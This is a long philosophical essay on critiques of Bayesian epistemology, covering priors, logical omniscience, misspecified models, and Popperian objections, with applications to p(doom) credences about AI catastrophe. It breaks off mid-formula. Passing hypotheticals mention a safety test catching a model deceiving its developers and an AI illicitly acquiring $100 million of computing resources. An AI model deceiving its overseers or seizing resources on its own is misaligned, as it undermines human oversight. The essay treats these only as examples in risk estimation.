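# Critiques of Bayesianism as a general theory of knowledge, and their bearing on credences about AI

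## What Bayesian epistemology demands: a prior and perfect logic

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief. According to it, belief comes in degrees, a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities, and new evidence changes them by a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, a long 2011 chapter by the philosopher of science Norton, calls it the leading account of how evidence supports scientific hypotheses and then examines problems that might defeat it. People who work on artificial intelligence often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The idea that everybody ought to have such a number and revise it in an orderly way is usually based on Bayesian epistemology.

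Bayesian epistemology is the claim that all rational belief, from a juror's opinion of a defendant to a physicist's opinion of dark matter, works by starting with probabilities and updating them on evidence. Critics reject this claim, but nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which follows algebraically from the definition of conditional probability. Bayesian statistics is also separate from the claim, because a statistician can write down a model and starting probabilities, put in the data and compute an answer without any view about rational belief in general.

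### Credences and the rule for changing them

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a proposition. The axioms of probability require that no credence be negative and that the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1. They also require that, if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" equal the sum of the credences in each.

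The rest of the theory concerns change. The credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of E's credence that falls on possibilities where H is true as well:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing else, should make her new credence in H equal to her old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. She first sets her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies her credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Her credence in H before the update is the prior, and her credence in H after it is the posterior.

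For comparing two hypotheses there is a handier form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a doctor gives odds of 1 to 9 that a patient has an infection (a credence of 0.1), and a positive test is 18 times as probable with the infection as without it. A positive test then raises the odds to 18 to 9, a credence of about 0.67. Evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. Norton points out that when the ratio is close to 1, the evidence lends the hypothesis no support.

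The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a person with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and collects $100 whether or not A is true, so she is certain to lose $5. Any breach of the axioms exposes her to a sure loss of this kind.

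She could refuse to bet, and for some propositions she should. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a bet that all human life will end within ten years. Buying it is irrational however sure someone is of winning, presumably because nobody would be around to collect. So betting behaviour cannot reveal someone's p(doom) or penalise a bad one. Defenders reply that the sure loss is only a symptom of the real fault, which is valuing the same bet differently under two descriptions. If so, the argument does cover extinction. Other defenders argue from the accuracy of credences, or from Cox's theorem, which derives the axioms from conditions on reasoning. None of these arguments is generally accepted, though most of the problems with Bayesianism lie outside the axioms.

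### The problem of the priors

The axioms and conditionalization govern how credences fit together and how they move. They leave the starting point almost entirely open.

Suppose two people are about to observe three ravens, each of which is either black or not. The first spreads her credence evenly over the eight possible colour sequences. After she sees two black ravens, her credence that the third is black is still 1/2. Even with a million ravens, she would never learn anything about the next bird from the birds before it. The second person spreads his credence evenly over the number of black ravens (none, one, two or three), and then evenly over the sequences with that number. He starts with a credence of 1/4 in "all three black" and 1/12 in "black, black, not black", so after two black ravens his credence that the third is black is 1/4 divided by 1/3, which is 3/4. The philosopher Rudolf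 Carnap compared these two priors and preferred the second because it permits learning from experience. But the probability axioms permit both, as well as a prior that makes a person more confident of a white raven with every black one. Norton concludes that the probability calculus doesn't justify learning from instances. Carnap's preferred prior allows such learning because it already assumes that ravens resemble one another.

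Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians add a further rule, usually the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favor any of them. For a die of unknown history this gives 1/6 per face, which seems right. But the ravens example already shows the problem, since both people were indifferent over different lists of possibilities.

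Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), illustrates the conflict clearly. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and nothing more is known. Indifference over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot, and indifference over areas gives 1/4. It also has a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, and indifference over volumes gives 1/8. The same event therefore gets three different probabilities, and indifference over higher powers of the length would give any number of others.

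The best reply comes from Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, who looked for priors that stay the same when one changes the units or restates the problem. This works in a similar puzzle about a square with a side between 1 and 4 centimetres. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 2 centimetres, and so does spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the area. The method fails for the cube factory, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the side shrinks to 0, and no even spread over an infinite range adds up to 1. Even where the method works, it relies on knowing which restatements leave the problem unchanged, so the prior no longer comes from ignorance alone.

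People apply indifference to the future of AI even though nobody knows its symmetries. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examined a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four safeguards. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity may ban the research; alignment may give powerful systems goals that spare us; or oversight may let people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom happens only if all four fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, which makes the probability of doom 6.25%.

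Grossi then splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the first kind is gone, so oversight now has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing. The result is 9.375%. Further ways of dividing the possibilities give further answers:

| How one divides the ways of surviving | Calculation | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Four safeguards | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
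| Oversight split in two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 9.375% |
| Oversight split in three | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833 | 10.4% |
| Four safeguards and one nobody has thought of | 0.5 to the fifth power | 3.125% |
| Four safeguards and four nobody has thought of | 0.5 to the eighth power | 0.39% |

The products are correct, but the step from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of one half, not "roughly" a third as Grossi says. Grossi also makes a bigger error by assuming both that successful alignment guarantees AI-based oversight and that this kind makes up only half of all successful oversight. Alignment has a 50% chance, so AI-based oversight does too, which makes oversight as a whole certain and the chance of doom zero. The 9.375% figure is correct if aligned AI provides oversight only half the time. These errors help the main point rather than hurt it. The largest figure in the table is more than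 25 times the smallest, and no evidence about AI accounts for the difference.

### Whether evidence washes out the prior

The standard Bayesian reply is that the starting point matters less and less as evidence comes in. Suppose one person has a prior of 0.01 in some hypothesis, another has a prior of 0.5, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in its favour. The first person's odds go from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99, a credence of about 0.91. The second person's go from even to 1,000 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. After another such piece of evidence, both credences are above 0.999. Their odds still differ by a factor of 99, as they always will, but their credences are now nearly equal. If the likelihood ratio is 1 instead, the two people stay at 0.01 and 0.5 however many such observations they make.

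Mathematicians have turned the reply into theorems showing that people with different priors must expect their opinions to merge as shared evidence accumulates. But the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the priors must already agree to a significant degree, that nothing guarantees agreement in any reasonable time, and that the agreement typically concerns predictions and not the theories behind them. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin 2025) proposes deciding first what posteriors ought to be like, and then admitting only priors that lead there by conditionalization. One such requirement is that credence in the true hypothesis should eventually become high and stay high. This excludes some stubborn priors, such as that of the person who learns nothing from ravens, but because it concerns the long run, it is less useful to someone who needs a credence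 about the next twenty years.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, bases an argument about AI on this weakness. The essay does not reject Bayesianism, and it grants the reasoner unlimited computing power and perfect logic. It calls a probability "canonical" if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The essay argues that P(doom) is not canonical, unlike the chance of an asteroid strike, which is canonical because astronomers can measure orbits.

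On one view of AI, catastrophe through misaligned goals is the default outcome, while on another, institutions will adapt and keep the technology safe. Both views are compatible with everything that has happened so far, and with another year without a catastrophe. If they predict the record to date equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so the odds between them stay close to the prior odds.

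A Bayesian might try to set the prior by simplicity. On a standard formal proposal, each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis halves its prior probability. The program's length depends on the programming language, but a theorem shows that it differs between any two languages by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Evidence soon outweighs this difference unless the likelihood ratio stays near 1, in which case the choice of language can keep affecting the conclusion.

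The choice of language can change the prior a lot. Suppose the high-risk view is 10 bits shorter than the low-risk view in one language and 10 bits longer in another. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in the first and 1 to 1,024 in the second. If the high-risk view puts doom at 90% and the low-risk view at 1%, the overall credence in doom is about 90% in the first language and about 1% in the second, so averaging over the two views barely moderates either extreme. The essay calls the translation cost between real views of AI "massive" but offers no measurement of it. This is a weakness, because both sides of the AI debate write in English and seem to understand each other well enough.

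The author adds that new evidence may push people in opposite directions. Suppose an AI company's new model finds a great many unknown security holes. One reader might raise their estimate of the risk because capabilities seem to be outrunning control, while another might lower theirs because they think the discovery will alert governments in time. People can't diverge this way over fully specified hypotheses, since each of those fixes the probability of the evidence for everyone, but they can over "doom", which bundles thousands of stories that people weight differently.

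A commenter on the essay objected that strong evidence is everywhere. People who argue about AI doom argue about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and the everyday world is full of information about all of these. An ideal reasoner could test the models behind each view, and the evidence would outweigh any prior. The author answered that even a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it discriminates between the competing models. Models come in parts, so one can keep whatever explains the present best and change only the part about the future. Two models built this way agree about everything to date, so no amount of computing will distinguish between them.

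The commenter has the stronger case on the facts. The essay's theorem assumes that the ratio is near 1 and does not prove it, and the author concedes in the same reply that the frameworks differ in accuracy on some points. Suppose one view gives a 60% chance that a safety test catches a model deceiving its developers, and the other gives 20%. A positive result then has a ratio of 3. Five independent positive results have a combined ratio of 243, which is enough to raise a credence of 0.01 in the first view to 0.71.

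The point about hybrids is harder to dismiss, but the same argument would make ordinary predictions arbitrary. Nelson Goodman made it about emeralds decades ago. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "all emeralds are green" and fits equally well "emeralds are green if observed before now and blue if observed later", so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Nobody concludes that predictions about future emeralds are arbitrary, because nearly everybody shares a prior that treats the second hypothesis as contrived. For AI, people disagree about which hybrid is the contrived one. The essay therefore establishes that p(doom) depends on the prior wherever the rival views make no competing predictions about anything observable, and how often that happens depends on what the views predict.

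The essay's second complaint is about the event itself, existential catastrophe, which some writers define as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, since a recovery might always come later, so any workable test for the event will misclassify some futures. This is a fair complaint about that definition, but it doesn't apply to an event like "no humans are alive in 2100".

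The author recommends that rival camps agree beforehand on a precursor, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own, and on which way its occurrence should move everyone's credence. They would then have an agreed piece of evidence to which a likelihood ratio could apply.

### Perfect logic

The discussion so far has assumed that the Bayesian reasoner's logic is perfect, a requirement of the probability axioms that philosophers call logical omniscience. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, so every logical truth must have credence 1. If A entails B, the credence in B also can't be lower than the credence in A, because B is true in every possibility where A is true.

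The Riemann hypothesis shows how demanding this requirement is. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The conjecture was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. It therefore follows from the axioms of mathematics, and a coherent agent who was certain of those axioms would have had credence 1 in it even in 1859. A mathematician who put it at 0.95 in October 2026 was incoherent. She would have sold a ticket for $95 that was bound to pay out $100, which is a Dutch book. But 0.95 looks like excellent judgement for someone who had seen the numerical evidence and no proof.

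Some Bayesians respond by treating the axioms as an ideal that people can only approach. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, weaken the requirement so that a person need not have a credence in a logical truth, but any credence she does have in it must be 1. Neither answer helps the mathematician in October. She already knew that, under the ideal, the right credence is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if its negation follows from the axioms.

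The same difficulty appears in the history of science. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed to the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for at least fifty years when Einstein worked out in 1915 that general relativity entails it. The result rightly made Einstein more confident in his theory. But he already knew the evidence, so his credence in it was 1, and dividing by 1 in Bayes' rule leaves his credence in the theory unchanged: Cr(H | E) = Cr(H). The rule therefore implies that Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support, a difficulty known as the problem of old evidence.

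In 1915 Einstein learned a logical fact, that general relativity entails Mercury's observed orbit. The natural repair is to let people be uncertain about logic and conditionalize on what they work out. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to drop the demand for certainty for all logical truths, and Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to drop it only for some, such as the statement that a given theory entails a given observation. If Einstein's credence in that statement was below 1, his discovery counts as learning and can raise his credence in the theory.

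Most theorems that make Bayesian epistemology attractive assume logical omniscience, and the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that relaxing this assumption would block the derivation of almost all of them. The repair also doesn't cover every case. John Earman imagined a physics student learning about general relativity. The first thing she hears about the theory is that it explains Mercury's orbit. Her credence in this logical fact starts at 1, so it never rises, yet she reasonably loses confidence in Newton's theory.

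This matters for credences about AI because much of the debate consists of arguments from facts that both parties already knew. Someone who reads such an argument and raises her credence from 5% to 20% may well be reasoning properly, but she is not conditionalizing on new evidence.

The most developed account of how to be uncertain about logic comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of a formal language, including unproved conjectures, and refines these probabilities over time. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the condition that the prices must meet.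 Roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps may earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms, because it protects a person only against bookmakers with bounded computing power, whereas the axioms protect against every possible bookmaker, including one who knows all of mathematics.

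If some class of statements keeps turning out true, a trader could profit by buying them, so their prices must rise, often long before anyone has the resources to check the statements one by one. If the truth values look random and, for example, one in ten statements is true, the prices settle near 10 cents. The algorithm also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities, without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference. This shows that rational uncertainty about mathematics is a consistent idea and that a computable procedure can have it.

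But the condition rules out only unlimited profits. A trader can still win any finite sum, and the prices can be absurd for the first thousand days. Algorithms that satisfy the condition can disagree on any given day about any open conjecture, so the problem of choosing a starting point also arises for mathematics. A mathematician in October 2026 could not have used the condition to show that 0.95 was a better credence in the Riemann hypothesis than 0.6.

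## Reasoning inside a model: Gelman and Shalizi, and Chapman

Conditionalization moves credence around a list of hypotheses, and somebody has to draw up the list first. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) based an objection to Bayesian epistemology on this fact in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. Andrew Gelman is one of the best-known Bayesian statisticians, and he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think Bayesian methods work well but most of the usual philosophy behind them is wrong. On the usual account, scientists learn as the posterior probabilities of rival theories rise and fall. Gelman and Shalizi think scientists learn most when they find that a model doesn't fit the data and build a better one.

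### Why updating can't escape a bad list

The support of the prior is roughly the set of hypotheses that start with some probability. Updating never adds a hypothesis to this set, because one with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. A physicist who came to believe general relativity purely by conditionalization must therefore have given it some credence even before anyone had stated it. Gelman and Shalizi call this "a truly remarkable form of Platonism".

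Theorems showing that Bayesian updating converges to the truth assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the prior allows. According to Gelman and Shalizi, this is practically never so in social science, where every model in use is false and an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. When a model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is exactly true, updating moves the posterior towards the hypothesis closest to the truth, but that hypothesis may still be a poor one.

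Suppose a coin is fair, but a statistician considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time. She gives each a prior of 1/2. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio is (0.4 × 0.6)^50 / (0.7 × 0.3)^50, or about 790 to 1 in favour of 40%. Her credence in a false hypothesis is now almost 0.999. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 10^29 to 1. If she lets others bet on heads at 3-to-2 odds, which she thinks are fair, she will lose money over time.

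In general, if one of two false hypotheses is closer to the truth, the odds in its favor grow exponentially with the amount of data. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average shortfall in log-likelihood compared with the true hypothesis. For a fair coin, it is about 0.020 per toss for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one, so the odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis grow by a factor of about e^0.067 per toss.

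If the statistician had instead considered 40% and 60%, which are equally far from the truth, the odds would depend only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of 32, which is ordinary after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, gives odds of about 430,000 to 1 for 60%. Later tosses will eventually wipe out that lead and produce an equally large one for tails. She would swing forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

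Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is the posterior predictive check, in which a statistician simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. With the original two hypotheses, the fitted model is practically a coin with 40% heads. In 1,000 tosses, such a coin gives 400 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the observed 500 is about 6.5 standard deviations too high. (After only 100 tosses, the gap is about 2 standard deviations, which is enough only to raise suspicion.) The check needs no rival hypothesis. Similarly, physicists around 1900 knew that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

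Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with a prior of, for example, 1% doesn't fix this by itself, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis and "none of the above" doesn't predict anything. The statistician could read it as "some other fixed chance of heads, all chances being equally likely", which gives 500 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The 40% hypothesis gives the same result a probability of about 1 in 29 billion, so the catch-all becomes far more probable despite its low prior. But this works only because she has guessed what kind of thing she overlooked, which makes the catch-all another specific hypothesis on her list.

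If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the enlarged model settles on a 50% chance of heads for each toss, even though anyone looking at the sequence could predict the next one. Gelman and Shalizi add that a catch-all hypothesis would generally change the posterior substantially, if one could calculate its likelihood.

The requirement to list everything in advance is reasonable for what Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, called a small world, meaning a simplified problem, such as a card game, whose possibilities a person can survey. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that Savage meant the requirement to apply to anything larger. The future of AI has far too many possibilities to survey in this way.

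Gelman and Shalizi's main research example is a study of income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his coworkers first fitted a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted each state's survey averages against the model's curves, the two didn't match. So they let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap in voting between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the posterior probability that either model was true. Bayesian inference was still important because it let them estimate a separate income effect for every state, including small states with few respondents. After the 2008 election the new model also failed, and they expanded it again.

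This practice gives the prior a different meaning. Most statisticians don't believe that their model contains the exact truth, so their credence in the whole set of hypotheses is 0, but a Bayesian prior must assign that set a probability of 1. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a testable part of the model, useful because it keeps estimates from fitting noise in the data. The posterior from such a model is a useful summary, but it need not be anyone's degree of belief.

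### Whether the checks are Bayesian after all

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, one of several commentaries published with the paper, agreed that checks are important but denied that they require going outside Bayesian inference. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve and fitted a straight line to them. His measure of upward bending gave a p-value of 0.116, which is too high to reject the line, although the bend is visible in the plot. He then added a term for curvature and updated in the ordinary Bayesian way. The posterior gave a 95% probability that this term was between 0.20 and 0.26, well away from zero.

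Kruschke argues that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep inventing measures of misfit until one gives a low p-value, while an analyst who likes the model can stop early. He recommends going straight to the larger model. This is good advice about p-values, though Gelman and Shalizi prefer plots anyway. But somebody still has to notice the bend before adding a term for it. Kruschke tentatively suggests that the noticing might be Bayesian too, since some psychologists describe perception as inference over a vast stock of possible patterns. Even then the problem would remain, because a pattern missing from the stock would still go unnoticed.

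Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder defended a "humble Bayesian", who keeps Bayesian confirmation as her main method of inference but also checks whether her models are good enough to support conclusions about the world. This is probably the most attractive of the replies, but her posterior still assumes that her model is adequate, and she doesn't get that assumption by updating. For example, her p(doom) of 10% means 10% if the future resembles one of the scenarios she considered.

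The philosopher Deborah Mayo urged Gelman and Shalizi in the opposite direction. In her error-statistical philosophy, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. Gelman and Shalizi had written that the best Bayesian practice has much in common with this approach, and Mayo welcomed this and encouraged them to build on it. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of responses to her later book, calls Gelman's claim to be an error statistician intriguing, given the anti-Bayesian preferences of both Mayo and Shalizi.

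Severity does add to the idea of a check, because a check can detect only the kind of error it is designed for, and the statistician has to choose which kind to test for. For the alternating coin, counting heads is a useless test, since the count is exactly 500. Counting the switches between heads and tails gives 999, while the model predicts about 500.

In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi restated their target as the idea that Bayesian statistics is an algorithm that ends by identifying one model as the most probable. None of these commentators defended that idea, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether the word "Bayesian" should cover model checking as well as updating.

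### A broken trend in AI

A case from November 2026 illustrates this, although the people involved did not present it as a lesson about Bayesianism. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures on how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower numbers mean better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

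A forecaster who was sure that the decline followed a straight line, and uncertain only about the slope, would have had a confident posterior near 0.022 by the end of 2025. Each new model in 2026 would have made her estimate a little steeper. No amount of updating would have led her to conclude that the line had bent, though she would have seen the bend if she had plotted the data against her line.

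She would then have needed a replacement, and people disagreed about what it should be. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, so two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power arrived together. If so, the steep decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that it's possible and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

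A more careful Bayesian could have included the hypothesis "the trend will bend at some point" from the start, and would then have noticed the bend without leaving her model. But the explanations for the bend imply different things about what happens next, and a hypothesis that merely allows for a bend gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

### What probability theory can express

Gelman and Shalizi object that the list of hypotheses is always too short. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues that probability theory cannot even express many hypotheses. His essay *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his website Meaningness, argues against the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who described probability theory as extended logic and as the only consistent rules for inference of any kind.

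Chapman's argument depends on the difference between propositional and predicate logic. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but doesn't represent the structure inside them. It can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it treats these as three unrelated statements. Predicate logic represents that structure with names for things, predicates such as "is mortal", relations such as "is the father of", and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x".

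Chapman illustrates the difference with monsters from Lewis Carroll. Suppose a snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum, which a Bayesian might write as P(boojum | snark) = 0.4. Probabilities belong to statements, and "snark" isn't a statement. Someone who took the formula literally might learn that Carlotta is a snark and conclude that Edward has a 40% chance of being a boojum. Human readers avoid this mistake because they understand that the formula is about a single creature. Predicate logic makes this explicit:

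for every x, P(x is a boojum | x is a snark) = 0.4

Replacing x with Edward then gives a proper statement about Edward. Chapman argues that this step depends on the quantifier, and probability theory has no quantifiers. It extends only propositional logic.

Jaynes relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox started from requirements that any sensible way of grading plausibility should meet, and argued that only probability theory meets them. Chapman thinks this doesn't help Jaynes, because the theorem is about propositional logic. He adds that Cox's original proof was wrong, as Gelman and Shalizi also mention, and that not all the requirements are intuitive. One of them is that a function representing negation be twice differentiable. Kevin Van Horn later derived a similar result from simpler requirements, but he too started from propositional logic. Even so,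 Chapman suspects that Cox was right in practice. The alternatives to probability theory seem to him to have few or no successful applications, and he thinks they fail where probability theory fails.

Chapman's thesis is too strong as a claim about mathematics. If there are only three snarks, "every snark is a boojum" is three statements joined by "and", which propositional logic can handle. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to assign probabilities to sentences with quantifiers when there are infinitely many things. If everything has a name, the probability of "some snark is a boojum" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things include a snark that is a boojum. The probabilities of the sentences without quantifiers then determine the probabilities of all the others. The market algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues also sets prices for sentences with quantifiers.

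One of Chapman's examples shows what this makes possible. He starts with the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA evidence then gives a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same creature. Chapman says probability theory doesn't cover how this evidence should change the general belief. But the probability that Arthur isn't the father, or Harold isn't, or the two are identical is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. So the probability that Edward has two fathers is at least 0.97, and our credence in the general belief should be at most 0.03.

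This reasoning relied partly on predicate logic, which established that two fathers for Edward would contradict the generalization. Predicate logic also makes the requirement of perfect logic harder to meet, because no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is a logical truth, as truth tables can in propositional logic. Chapman is also right that formulas can combine probability and predicate logic in more difficult ways, with a probability inside a quantifier inside another probability. Logicians have studied restricted systems of this kind, but he reports that a general theory is still out of reach.

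Van Horn, who defends Jaynes, concedes that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic and says he had thought this too obvious to mention. In his view, people need predicate logic to build mathematical models and reason about their properties. Probability is then left only for weighing evidence once there is a model. This division is sensible, but accepting it means abandoning Jaynes's claim that the rules of probability cover every kind of inference.

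### Choosing and interpreting a model

Chapman thinks, more broadly, that choosing a formal model and connecting it to the world takes a kind of judgement that no formalism provides. This claim would hold even if somebody unified probability and predicate logic. He calls such reasoning meta-rational. Even "P(3) = 1/6" depends on it. The formula is true of a fair six-sided die and false of a twenty-sided one, and a person has to know which die is meant, throw it properly and read the result. Scientists regularly run a statistics program correctly and then draw a conclusion that the output doesn't support.

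A Bayesian could answer with the simplicity prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. If the world is computable, the right model would already be among those hypotheses, so nobody would need to think of it. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and someone would still have to decide which observations to include and how to encode them.

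Chapman goes too far in the other direction when he writes that formal rationality has "nothing to offer" on where models come from. In the voting study, plots of where a formal model fit the data poorly gave Gelman's team a good idea of how to change it. A person had to decide to make those plots and recognise what was wrong, but the formal work narrowed the search for a better model a lot.

The four-safeguard model of AI doom depends on the same kind of judgement. The multiplication is correct for any list of safeguards, so anyone who doubts this list has to argue about AI.

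## Whether theories and future events have probabilities: Popper and Deutsch

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that every theory is a conjecture that people can only criticise, and that giving it a probability adds nothing. In his view, scientists look for mistakes in a theory by argument and experiment, and drop it when the criticism succeeds. A theory that survives is still a conjecture, and nothing makes it probable. Gelman and Shalizi share Popper's idea that scientists learn by refuting models, but they keep probabilities inside the models.

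One of Popper's arguments against probabilistic induction was that a universal law covers so many cases that its prior must be zero, and no evidence can raise a credence of zero (*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, 2020). Carnap's preferred prior does have this consequence. If there are n ravens, it gives "all of them are black" a credence of 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. After seeing 99 black ravens, a person with this prior is 99% sure that the next one is black, but if the supply of ravens is endless, her credence in the law is still zero.

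But the axioms also permit her to start with a different prior. Suppose she gives the law a credence of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 in Carnap's way. The probability of 99 black ravens in a row is 1 if the law is true and 1/100 under Carnap's prior. After she sees them, her credence in the law rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates another of Popper's proofs. If two rival laws both entail the evidence, the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Popper called this result "shattering", but it is only what happens when the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the green emeralds.

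### Deutsch's three arguments

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, is the best-known living defender of Popper's view. His *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* attacks the idea that science aims to raise our credence in true theories. He thinks science aims at explanatory theories, which are conjectures about what exists and how it produces what we observe.

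Deutsch argues that whatever science tries to maximise is not a probability. If it were, and the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun had 0.9 of it, the theory's negation would have 0.1. Deutsch says the negation should have none, because it explains nothing. He also points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet a physicist who has both understands far more than one who has neither. And if physicists expect to replace all their best theories eventually, they must believe that those theories are false, even though their deepest knowledge is in those theories and not in the true statements that deny them.

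This shows that credence is a bad measure of a theory's worth. A Bayesian can agree, because credence is only meant to measure how strongly someone believes that a statement is true. "Something powers the sun" deserves a credence near 1 but is useless as physics. A theory may be valuable because it explains a lot or predicts accurately, and its value and the value of its negation need not add up to 1.

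The argument from false theories does require Bayesians to explain what justifies engineers in relying on general relativity. If the credence that the theory is exactly true is near zero, that credence can't be the justification. Engineers must rely on something like "general relativity will predict this satellite's clock accurately enough", which can have a high credence. Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, agrees that physicists rightly expect both theories to pass any experiment that anyone currently proposes. On his definition of expectation, which uses no numbers, a theory leads us to expect a result if any other result would create a problem for the theory. An engineer can use this definition to work out what to expect, but not how much to spend on a backup in case it doesn't happen.

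These arguments don't apply to a p(doom), because it is a credence in an event, and "Humans will be extinct in 2100" explains no more than its negation does.

### The Popper–Miller theorem

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) went further and argued that evidence never inductively supports a hypothesis, even when it raises the hypothesis's probability. They split a hypothesis H into two statements, "H or E" and "H or not-E", which together are equivalent to H. The evidence E entails "H or E". They took "H or not-E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence.

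"H or not-E" is false only if E is true and H is false, so before anyone learns E its probability is

P(H or not-E) = 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H | E))

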